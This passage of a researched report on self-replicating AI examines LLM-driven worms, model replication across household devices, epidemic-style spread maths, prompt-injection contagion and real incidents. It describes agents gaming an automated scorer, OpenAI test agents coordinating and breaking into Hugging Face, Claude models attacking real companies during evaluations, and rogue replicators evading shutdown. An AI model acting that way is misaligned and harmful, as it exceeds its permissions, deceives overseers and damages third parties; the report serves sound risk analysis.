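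A second attempt helps an adaptive worm much more than a conventional one. A fixed exploit that fails on a patched machine will fail every time. A language model's output varies, so a new copy may choose a different approach or write the same attack without the earlier mistake. It may also have new passwords, because the copies share any they find. With a 44% chance of success each time, two independent attempts would take over about 69% of machines, close to the 70% that the worm actually took over.

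The attempts were not fully independent, because some machines were harder than others. Guan and colleagues averaged the success rates of the individual machines, weighting each machine equally, and got 52% for machines with documented software flaws and 55% for those with more general weaknesses, such as default passwords. The success rate over all attempts is lower because many of the failures were on the hard machines. The spread slowed late in the runs, when mostly hard machines were left.

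On a defended network, dozens of failed attacks in a week would give a security team many chances to notice the worm, but the simulated company had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection. Guan and colleagues did not try to make the worm hide, though a criminal probably would. Every machine was also vulnerable, so the worm never had to search for a weak one among many secure ones. The network was flat, so any machine could contact any other. The researchers call this a worst case because even basic divisions within the network would have limited the spread.

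### Attacks based on new security advisories

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, the developer or a security organisation normally publishes an advisory so that users know to install the patch. Attackers read these advisories too. To test whether the worm could use them, Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. The model's training had ended before then, so its training data could not have included these flaws, but the harness could look up published information about them during the attack.

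The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on two Linux flaws, for which a single document with public instructions was enough. The third flaw, in a program for writing and running code in a web browser, was harder to exploit, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts.

A worm's author therefore doesn't have to know every exploit before releasing the worm. Guan and colleagues say their worm can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure, which would leave defenders much less time than the months they had before WannaCry.

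The test was narrower than that claim may suggest. The worm did not discover any unknown flaws, and for the two Linux flaws, the document described the problem and included instructions for exploiting it. The researchers also put the relevant information in the worm's store of reference material, since the test network had no direct internet access. It is still unclear whether a worm on the open internet could reliably pick out the right advisory, or use one that contains no instructions.

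### What the worm did badly

The worm was better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them, and its success depended on the type of attack:

| Type of attack | Weakness correctly identified | Weakness exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator rights (other than on Windows) | 94% | 72% |
| Attacks on network services | 87% | 63% |
| Attacks using passwords and other credentials | 81% | Between 34% and 49% |
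| Gaining administrator rights on Windows | 77% | Between 34% and 49% |
| Attacks on websites | 74% | Between 34% and 49% |

In 66% of the failed exploitation attempts, the worm found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique, but the attack contained a mistake, such as a syntax error or a wrong setting. In another 25%, it searched for the right kind of weakness but couldn't locate it on the machine.

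Websites were difficult because the model had to work out how an unfamiliar site was structured from its replies, and it often made up addresses. Guan and colleagues suggest that Windows was difficult because most of what models have read about administering it assumes a person clicking through menus, which the model had to translate into commands. Attacks with stolen passwords depended partly on luck, because the password for one machine was usually stored on another.

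Most of these failures are mistakes in writing code and commands, and language models have been improving quickly at both. Guan and colleagues therefore expect the failure rate to fall with better models, which seems likely. But better models won't help when no copy has found a needed password or when there are too few processors.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

An adaptive worm like this one needs a powerful processor within reach. Zhou and Freeman, who work on the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (the Frontier Red Team), asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) whether a replicator could do without one. They were interested in household devices, such as smart ovens and the boxes that connect televisions to the internet, because these are numerous and often badly secured. Centrum.cz's *Umělá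 inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech account of the study, notes that some off-brand television boxes ship with an open debugging port, which lets a stranger send them commands.

The study contains several separate experiments, and some news reports run them together:

| Experiment | Model | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap hardware | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 real Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
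| Setting up an inference server on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Nine types of hardware | Succeeded on eight |
| Passing notes to later copies | Qwen3.5-9B | Set-up tasks | Success rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% |
| Spreading across a network | GLM-5.2, which installed Llama 3.1 8B | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across all 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 words a minute. This shows that about $825 worth of devices can run a fairly capable model, but the researchers set it up themselves and nothing spread.

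In the second experiment, a model did the setup. The hardware included a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and developers, Apple computers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, Intel servers and specialised processors from Google and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A conventional worm's author would have to prepare for each of these in advance. The result is good evidence that a small model can adapt to different machines, but several of them are far more powerful than the computer in an oven, and the Google and AMD processors are normally found in data centres.

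The third experiment tested whether later copies could benefit from the experience of earlier ones. Each copy of Qwen3.5-9B tried to set up an inference server and then left notes for its successors, and later copies succeeded more often. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate reached 84% by the fifth generation. The model's weights didn't change, so all the improvement came from the notes. A replicator could therefore improve without training as it spreads, just as Guan and colleagues' worm benefits when its copies share passwords. In a real outbreak, however, a copy would have to finish the set-up before it could pass anything on, unless it could send its notes to copies elsewhere.

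### What spread across the emulated devices

The network experiment is the closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud machines running software that imitates an Android device. Each had a debugging port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. It connected to a device, transferred the files, started an inference server and moved on to the next. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four trials and seven in the fifth.

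GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on the emulated devices. Tom's Hardware points out that it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. As in the Palisade tests, where Claude installed Qwen, one model directed the copying of another model's weights. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would have stopped the spread, which is the weakness that a replicator on household devices is supposed to avoid.

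No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers let the other models ask a larger one for help, but the models didn't use this option effectively. Small models can do many of the steps, but they make mistakes when they have to do them all in order. So far, the models that can complete the whole sequence are too large for the devices.

The worm in Guan and colleagues' study also used a fairly small model, but that model ran on a processor with 80 GB of memory, about 20 times as much as the best of the television boxes, and had specialised tools for the copying. These differences may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. Together, the studies suggest that a better harness could close part of the gap even without further improvements in small models.

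### How much computing household devices could supply

Kimwolf, one of the largest known networks of hijacked household devices, contains more than two million machines, most of them off-brand television boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, using 15 devices for each copy. The devices' total computing power would equal that of about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which data centres use to run AI models.

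At about 50,000 devices per processor, two million devices would match only about 40 processors. A worm could get the same computing power by capturing five servers with eight such processors each. The estimate is also optimistic, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would exchange data more slowly. Tom's Hardware adds that the traffic would be easy to detect.

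The low speed would also slow a replicator's spread. A conventional worm can start its payload within seconds, but Zhou and Freeman estimate that, on the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up an inference server on a new device, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma estimate is equivalent to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per device.

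A replicator's author could avoid much of this delay. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that uses ordinary code for routine steps and calls the model only when something unexpected happens, and Guan and colleagues' copying tools already work somewhat like this. Most infected devices also wouldn't need to hold a model. A few stronger computers could do the reasoning, while household devices served mainly as places to hide and as routes into other machines.

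Zhou and Freeman describe a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They also mention a powerful model that breaks into data centres and one that obtains computing power by scamming people, and they do not claim to know which form a real replicator would take.

### Replies to Anthropic's study

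Critics, including the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, said Anthropic's tests were simplified and did not show the self-replication its warning described, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The test on real household devices involved no copying by a model, and the test of spread used a very large model on emulated devices, so no single experiment showed a small model replicating itself on real devices.

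Anthropic agrees that this gap exists. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the study's own statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman also describe the network result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices, because of the open port. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether separate successes justify warning that the complete process may be months away.

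Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, went further. According to the Dispute Index, he wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. He is right that there was no hacking, and GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. His last criticism is less convincing. The task was simpler than a real attack, but every other open-weight model failed at it when working without GLM-5.2. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

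Saxton tried a much smaller experiment at home. He installed a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, and gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, but it shows how unreliable models that fit easily on cheap hardware can be.

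### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models (up to about 30 billion parameters) will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. The date is their rough estimate, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability.

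A model's general ability is a reasonable but imperfect guide to whether it can replicate. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it accounted for only about half the variation in how often agents copied themselves. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to pass Anthropic's test, so the lowest score at which a model could pass is unknown. A somewhat weaker model might succeed, especially with a better harness, and small models would then be able to replicate sooner than predicted. But a small model could also match GLM-5.2's overall score and still lose track of a long sequence of steps.

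Nobody seems to have tested the forecast yet. When Saxton wrote on 22 October 2026, the forecast's date was still more than two months away. The simplest test would be to repeat the exercise on the eight emulated devices with a new model of 30 billion parameters or fewer. Success would confirm the forecast about capability, but it would not answer Shwartz-Ziv's objection. To answer that, the small model would have to get into real devices, run on them at their actual speed and direct the next round of copying from there.

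## How fast copies multiply, and what limits them

A replicator that can copy itself once may still die out. Whether it spreads depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it disappears. The idea comes from the study of infectious diseases and applies equally well to prompts and to agents that carry their own weights.

### Contacts times chance of success

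Suppose each copy tries to infect *k* targets during its lifetime, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, a copy then makes

R = *kp*

new copies. The first copy makes R copies, those make R² between them, and the *n*th generation has Rⁿ copies on average. The generations grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose *p* = 0.63, the overall success rate of AgentWorm in private tests. If each copy contacts only one other agent, the worm needs five successes in a row to travel five hops, which has a probability of 0.63⁵, or about 10%. If each copy contacts three agents, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible five-hop paths. Each has the same 10% chance of success, so the worm completes about 24 of them on average.

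| Contacts per copy | R | Average number of copies in the fifth generation | Chance that the outbreak dies out by bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | Certain |
| 2 | 1.26 | 3 | 34% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 24 | 7% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that clean targets never run out. With three contacts, most of the 7% chance of dying out comes from the first copy, which has a 5% chance of failing all three times. Once there are a few dozen copies, they are very unlikely to all fail.

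Most of the laboratory tests follow a single chain of infections, so they measure only *p*. The number of contacts depends on how people have connected their agents, which is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory. The average number of contacts can also be misleading. If 99 agents each contact one other and a single agent contacts 201, the average is three, but most outbreaks would die out unless they reached the agent with 201 contacts.

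Small differences in R compound over many generations. If one variant of a replicator has an R of 1.89 and another has an R of 2, the second will multiply about three times as much as the first over 20 generations. *Personality self-replicators* warns that evolutionary dynamics could make the threat from self-replicators escalate quickly once it exists. This can happen even if no agent wants to spread, as long as copies vary, they pass on their differences, and some of those differences affect how often they get copied.

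### When targets run out

Trying to infect a target that is already infected doesn't add a copy. If copies pick their targets at random and a share *s* of the targets is still uninfected, the effective reproduction number is R × *s*. If R is 1.89, the effective number falls to 1 when 53% of the targets are still uninfected. Copies still spread after that, but each generation is smaller than the last.

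If each copy makes its three attempts and then stops, a large outbreak ends with about 76% of the targets infected, according to the standard epidemic formula. The other 24% escape because the last copies waste their attempts on targets already infected. If copies are never removed and keep trying, they eventually reach everyone, as happened in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town.

### Agent Smith

The largest simulation of this kind used an image. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, set up populations of agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, a version of the model that the image attack on email assistants targeted. Each agent had a role to play, a short memory of recent conversations and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software divided the agents into random pairs, with one asking and one answering:

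1. The asking agent plans what to talk about, and a retrieval program picks the image from its album that best fits the plan.
2. The agent writes a question about the image and sends both to its partner.
3. The partner answers and adds the image to its own album.

The researchers altered one image, changing either every pixel slightly or only a thin border. They tuned the changes so that the retrieval program would pick the image whatever the plan was, and so that both agents would produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. The harness copied the image, so the image didn't drift like AgentWorm's text, which a model had to write out at every hop. The attacker's image caused all of this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that agents spread anything on their own.

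In a population of 256 agents, one infected album led about 98% of the agents to produce the harmful sentence by the 24th round. An attacker who tampered with one agent per round by hand could reach at most an eighth of them in 32 rounds. Instructions written as ordinary text, or printed inside an image, infected none of the agents, so the spread depends on the specially tuned image.

Gu and colleagues then scaled the population up to one million, and almost every agent was infected before the 32nd round. To save computing time, they started with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's opening figure describes the run as starting from a single agent. Starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, according to their formula. The difference is small because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. In the ideal case, infecting a billion agents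 takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

Their equation for the spread is

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

Here *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, β is the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The first term is the rate of new infections. It contains (1 − *c*) because only clean agents can become infected, and it is halved because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The second term is the rate of recovery.

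If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out. For example, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the share settles at 75%. If γ rises to 0.4, the infection dies out.

This is the same threshold as R = 1. A carrier asks questions in half of the rounds, so early in an outbreak it infects β/2 others per round. It stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R = β/2γ. An imperfect defence can therefore work by making infection less likely, cleaning agents faster, or both. But Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that met the condition, and left finding one as an open problem.

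In the simulation, agents recovered only when newer images pushed the altered one out of a full album. Cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the spread. In the 16th round, 44% to 56% of agents produced the harmful sentence, compared with 78% to 90% with the larger album. The infection still reached 90% of agents about seven rounds later.

The simulation makes several assumptions that favour the attacker. Any agent can meet any other, while real agents mostly deal with the same few agents, so an infection would run out of uninfected agents locally before it reached the next group. Nobody looks for infected agents or cleans them. The researchers also tuned the image on the same models that the agents ran. The image that worked in a population divided between two models had been tuned on both. The equation treats β and γ as constants, although defenders would presumably try to change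 them as soon as they noticed an outbreak.

### Moving the weights

R is the average number of new copies each copy makes, and it doesn't include how long they take to make. An R of 2 is an emergency if each generation takes an hour, and a much smaller problem if it takes a month. An agent that replicates by copying its model weights spends part of that time transferring a very large file.

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up about 54 GB, or 432 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is common between servers, transfers that in about seven minutes. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, it takes six hours. The same arithmetic for other replicators gives:

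| What the replicator copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text files of an OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade used it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
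| A model of 1 TB, roughly the size of GLM-5.2 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it shortens the transfer and lets the model fit on cheaper hardware. These times are for one copy, and sending a 54 GB file to three targets over the same home connection takes 18 hours. A slow connection therefore limits how many targets an agent can reach as well as how fast it reaches them.

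A new copy can avoid the slow upload by downloading the weights from a public model library, as some of Palisade's agents did. Over a fast connection between data centres, the transfer time hardly matters, and most of the time in each hop goes to breaking in and setting up the inference server.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The Decoder reports that Palisade's agent took about 50 minutes per successful hop. Palisade's public simulator uses the group's measured times and success rates, and assumes that every copy keeps replicating and that the supply of targets is unlimited. In that scenario, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours, which means the number doubles every 53 minutes.

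Palisade presents this as an upper limit because its test conditions were so easy. If the number of copies kept doubling at that rate for another 12 hours, it would reach 169 million. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two high-end processors in the experiment, so that many copies would need 338 million processors. The assumption of unlimited targets would have to fail within a day, and probably much sooner.

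Another problem with the figure is that the copies would be of Qwen, which succeeded much less often than Claude. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, there are 16 rounds of attempts in 12 hours. At Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,000. This closely matches the simulator's result, though the simulator may calculate it differently. At the 19% success rate of Qwen3.5-122B on the first target, the number of copies reaches only about 16.

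The headline number describes a population in which every copy is as capable as Opus, and no experiment has produced one. The total could rise quickly if open-weight models reach Opus's success rate, since a fourfold increase in *p* raises it about 800 times, from 16 to 13,000.

### Slow copies on household devices

In Anthropic's scenario of a replicator running on television boxes, each set-up takes more than a day, and the 133,000 copies of Gemma that could fit on two million boxes would together match only about 40 data-centre processors.

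Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device, but the copies would share that work. If each copy used 15 devices, two million devices would support about 133,000 copies, and growing from one copy to that many takes about 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, Anthropic's range for Gemma, this would take 50 to 106 days if every attempt succeeded and nobody cleaned any devices. If each copy had to work out the set-up separately for each of its 15 devices, the spread would take between two and four and a half years.

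Removal matters a great deal over periods like these. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) cites figures for Mirai, a conventional worm that infected household devices from 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If devices were cleaned at a steady rate, the average infection lasted about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without it.

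If a copy fits on one device and takes 28 to 51 hours to set up the next, as Anthropic estimates for Qwen3.5-9B, it could make at most 2.6 to 4.7 new copies in 5.5 days. Quarantine alone would therefore not bring R below 1, but failed attempts and a shortage of insecure devices might.

A copy of Gemma is much more fragile, because each of its 15 boxes holds two of the model's layers and the model stops working if any box drops out. At Mirai's removal rates, a group of 15 would lose its first box after an average of 9 hours with quarantine, or 17 hours without, but setting up the next copy takes at least 71 hours. Unless the replicator kept spare boxes or replaced lost ones quickly, R would be far below 1 and the replicator would die out. The estimate of 133,000 copies is therefore the number the devices could hold, which may be many more than could stay running.

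These calculations use removal rates from a different kind of malware. A replicator that adapts to each device might hide better than Mirai, or its unusual traffic might expose it sooner. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects a trade-off between stealth and speed. Spreading faster raises R by increasing the number of contacts a copy makes per day, but it probably also lowers R by getting the copy removed sooner.

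Anthropic warns that such a replicator has no central off switch. Its population will still shrink if R stays below 1, but if R stays slightly above 1, the infection can persist at a low level for years. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for that possibility and to make spreading harder.

### Copies that pay their own way

A replicator can also get computing power legally, or at least pay for it. Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. The growth of an agent that pays for its computing power is limited more by money than by the supply of insecure machines.

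A copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs $36 a day to run if its processor costs $1.50 an hour. A copy that earns $30 a day runs out of money and stops, while one that earns $72 can pay for itself and a second copy. If the second copy earns as much, the two can pay for four. The companies that rent out the servers can cut the copies off, but the agent can make this harder by renting in several countries. The Decoder reports that Palisade, which ran its own experiment across four countries, thought stopping a rogue agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare".

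Large-scale growth of this kind depends most of all on each copy continuing to earn more than it costs to run as the number of copies increases. One agent may well find $72 worth of work a day. A million agents costing $36 a day each would have to earn more than $13 billion a year just to stay running, and they would be competing with one another for the same customers or victims. Income per copy would fall as the number of copies grew, much as R falls when clean targets run out.

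Rogue agents would also compete with lawful businesses. Anyone can rent the same processors and run the same open-weight models, so competition would push the price of routine work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving a rogue agent little money to pay for growth. TechRadar mentions the possibility that a replicator on household devices could sell its model's output through a freelancing service. A group of 15 television boxes producing 0.39 tokens per second would generate about 34,000 tokens a day, worth $2 even at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4's output in 2023. The boxes would cost the replicator nothing, but $2 would rent a $1-an-hour processor for only two hours a day.

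Rogue agents would have a clearer advantage in fraud, extortion and other work that lawful businesses avoid. The size of their population would then depend on how much money they could take before victims, banks and police responded. An agent could also break into the machines it needs instead of paying for them, and it would then again face the same limits as a worm.

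## What has happened outside the laboratory

Rogue agents that pay for their own servers exist only in calculations so far. On the open internet, people have released conventional worms, malware that queries a language model, and an agent instructed to destroy humanity. In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Press reports on these cases have often failed to distinguish what copied itself from what did not.

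### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT appeared in April 2023, about a week after AutoGPT's release. An anonymous user gave AutoGPT five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality, and let it run without approving each step. In the video and tweets the user published, the agent searched for the most destructive weapons and took notes on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It also tried to recruit a second agent, which refused to help.

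The agent did not copy itself, and the only effect was some publicity. An agent told to become immortal has an obvious reason to make copies, so the case mainly shows how little agents could do in 2023. A person chose the agent's goals, and the only record is what that person decided to show.

### Malware that consults a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun to use malware that changes its behaviour with the help of AI while it runs. One example is PROMPTFLUX. According to Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools*, it uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its source code every hour and saves the disguised version among the programs that start with the computer. It then tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Antivirus software recognises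 much malware by its code, so a program that changes every hour is harder to detect.

PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini only to rewrite its code. Ordinary code copies the file to any drives the computer can reach, so PROMPTFLUX is self-replicating malware but not a self-replicating agent. The rewriting could still help it spread, because a copy that avoids removal for longer has more time to make others. But the malware can't keep changing without access to Gemini, which Google can withdraw.

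Google's analysts judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* also calls it experimental. Somebody was trying out the idea, but there is no known damage. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) emphasised attackers who used AI to save time on reconnaissance and on writing deceptive messages and malware.

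### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm did far more damage, although no AI model controlled it. It began spreading in September 2025 through npm, the public registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials and published any it found. If these included npm credentials, it used them to release infected versions of the developer's packages, which then infected other people's computers. By late September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave followed in November.

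The worm followed fixed instructions, and no language model directed it while it ran. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks suspected that its author had used one to write part of the code. A model was unnecessary for running the worm because thousands of developers kept credentials on their computers in much the same way, so one method worked on all of them.

### Injected instructions on Moltbook

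Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in late January 2026. Many of its early members ran on OpenClaw. Because agents with lasting memory read strangers' posts there, the site meets most of the conditions for a self-replicating prompt, and people soon tried to exploit it. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, found about 500 posts containing hidden instructions for agents.

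That is a count of attempts. To show that a prompt had replicated, somebody would have to trace it from a post into an agent's memory and then into that agent's own posts. Nobody seems to have published such a trace from Moltbook.

The site's posts are also weak evidence of what agents do, because people could write them. The security company Wiz found that a badly protected database let outsiders alter posts, and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. One person could therefore have posted the same message under many agents' names. The well-documented infections of OpenClaw agents all come from researchers' private tests.

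### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in a test at OpenAI rather than with an attacker. In early July, the company used tens of thousands of agents to test whether its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models.

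The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw in each target program, but the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs have no solution that uses it. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to work together or to attack an outside company.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers, the units that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents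 four days later.

### A large population without self-replication

There were many agents because OpenAI had started that many. On the published evidence, their reproduction number was zero, meaning that no agent started another. Wijk and colleagues show that many more agents joined the message board when OpenAI launched further sets on July 10 and 11. An agent whose run ended was replaced only if OpenAI started another. By the morning of July 12, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little of use.

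OpenAI's technical report describes an episode in May, before the Hugging Face hack, in which separate agents in separate environments came across one another's notes. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) instead says that a model "spun out multiple iterations of itself".

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that founded the July message board handed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low. The handoff is closer to copying, because the successor had the same task and received a file of its predecessor's research. But OpenAI had launched the successor, which came across the board on its own, so the founder did not start it or give it anywhere to run.

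The plan spread from agent to agent. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the research would help everyone on the board and to a general inclination to help other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. OpenAI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident.

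As with the web page in one version of AgentWorm, the text on the board stayed in one place, so it did not change from copy to copy. An operator can stop this kind of spread by removing the board, but the agents could build another.

Agents that run the same model also tend to act alike, so a plan that persuades one will probably persuade many. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started to build a game at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name. Copies made by a replicator would probably be just as uniform. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from the Hugging Face attack and two other cases that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups.

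The agents' work also remained after they were gone. On July 5, OpenAI took offline the system that held an earlier message board, and by July 8 agents had built a new board. The model behind the new board had been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned the habit during training. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A group of agents can therefore pass on knowledge and access without copying itself, and an operator who stops every agent may still have to find what they left behind.

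The attack also provides evidence that the replication experiments lack. Air and colleagues' targets were undefended machines with planted weaknesses, whereas these agents broke into a working company, Hugging Face, without a person directing them. The agents also started new workloads on machines connected to Hugging Face's, which is access a replicator would need. They used their access to look for clues about the test. They had resources that a replicator on one stolen processor would lack, since hundreds of them worked together and some had budgets large enough to run for days.

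The agents ran on models that OpenAI hosted, so the company could shut them down centrally, unlike an agent that copies its own weights onto stolen machines. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and by July 23 had reported that the whole family of internal models was shut down, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

The incident is evidence of propensity, but mostly in one unusual model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

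The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated or present the agents' motives too kindly. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of the agents' behavior.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

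OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no other case as serious.

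In each incident, Claude had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
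| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

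Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in the first three incidents, and in each of the four, one instance worked alone. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

In Anthropic's account, the malicious package did not behave like a worm, although it looks most like one. Mythos 5 published it on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's security systems removed it. The 15 systems that ran it got it from the registry, and Anthropic does not describe any of them passing it on. Mythos 5 used the credentials it obtained to enter a security company's database as part of its search for the secret text, whereas Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish more infected packages.

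How the package got onto the registry is more relevant to self-replication. The model needed a registry account, which required an email address. Many email services require a phone number, so the model tried several ways to raise money for one, but failed each time. It then found a free email service that didn't require a phone number and opened both accounts. AISI's RepliBench had tested models on similar steps in simulation. Mythos 5 took some of them on the real internet to finish another task, without anyone suggesting them. An agent trying to rent its own server would need the same skills, as well as money, which Mythos 5 failed to raise.

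Anthropic first treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks that explanation relied too much on the models' own statements. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

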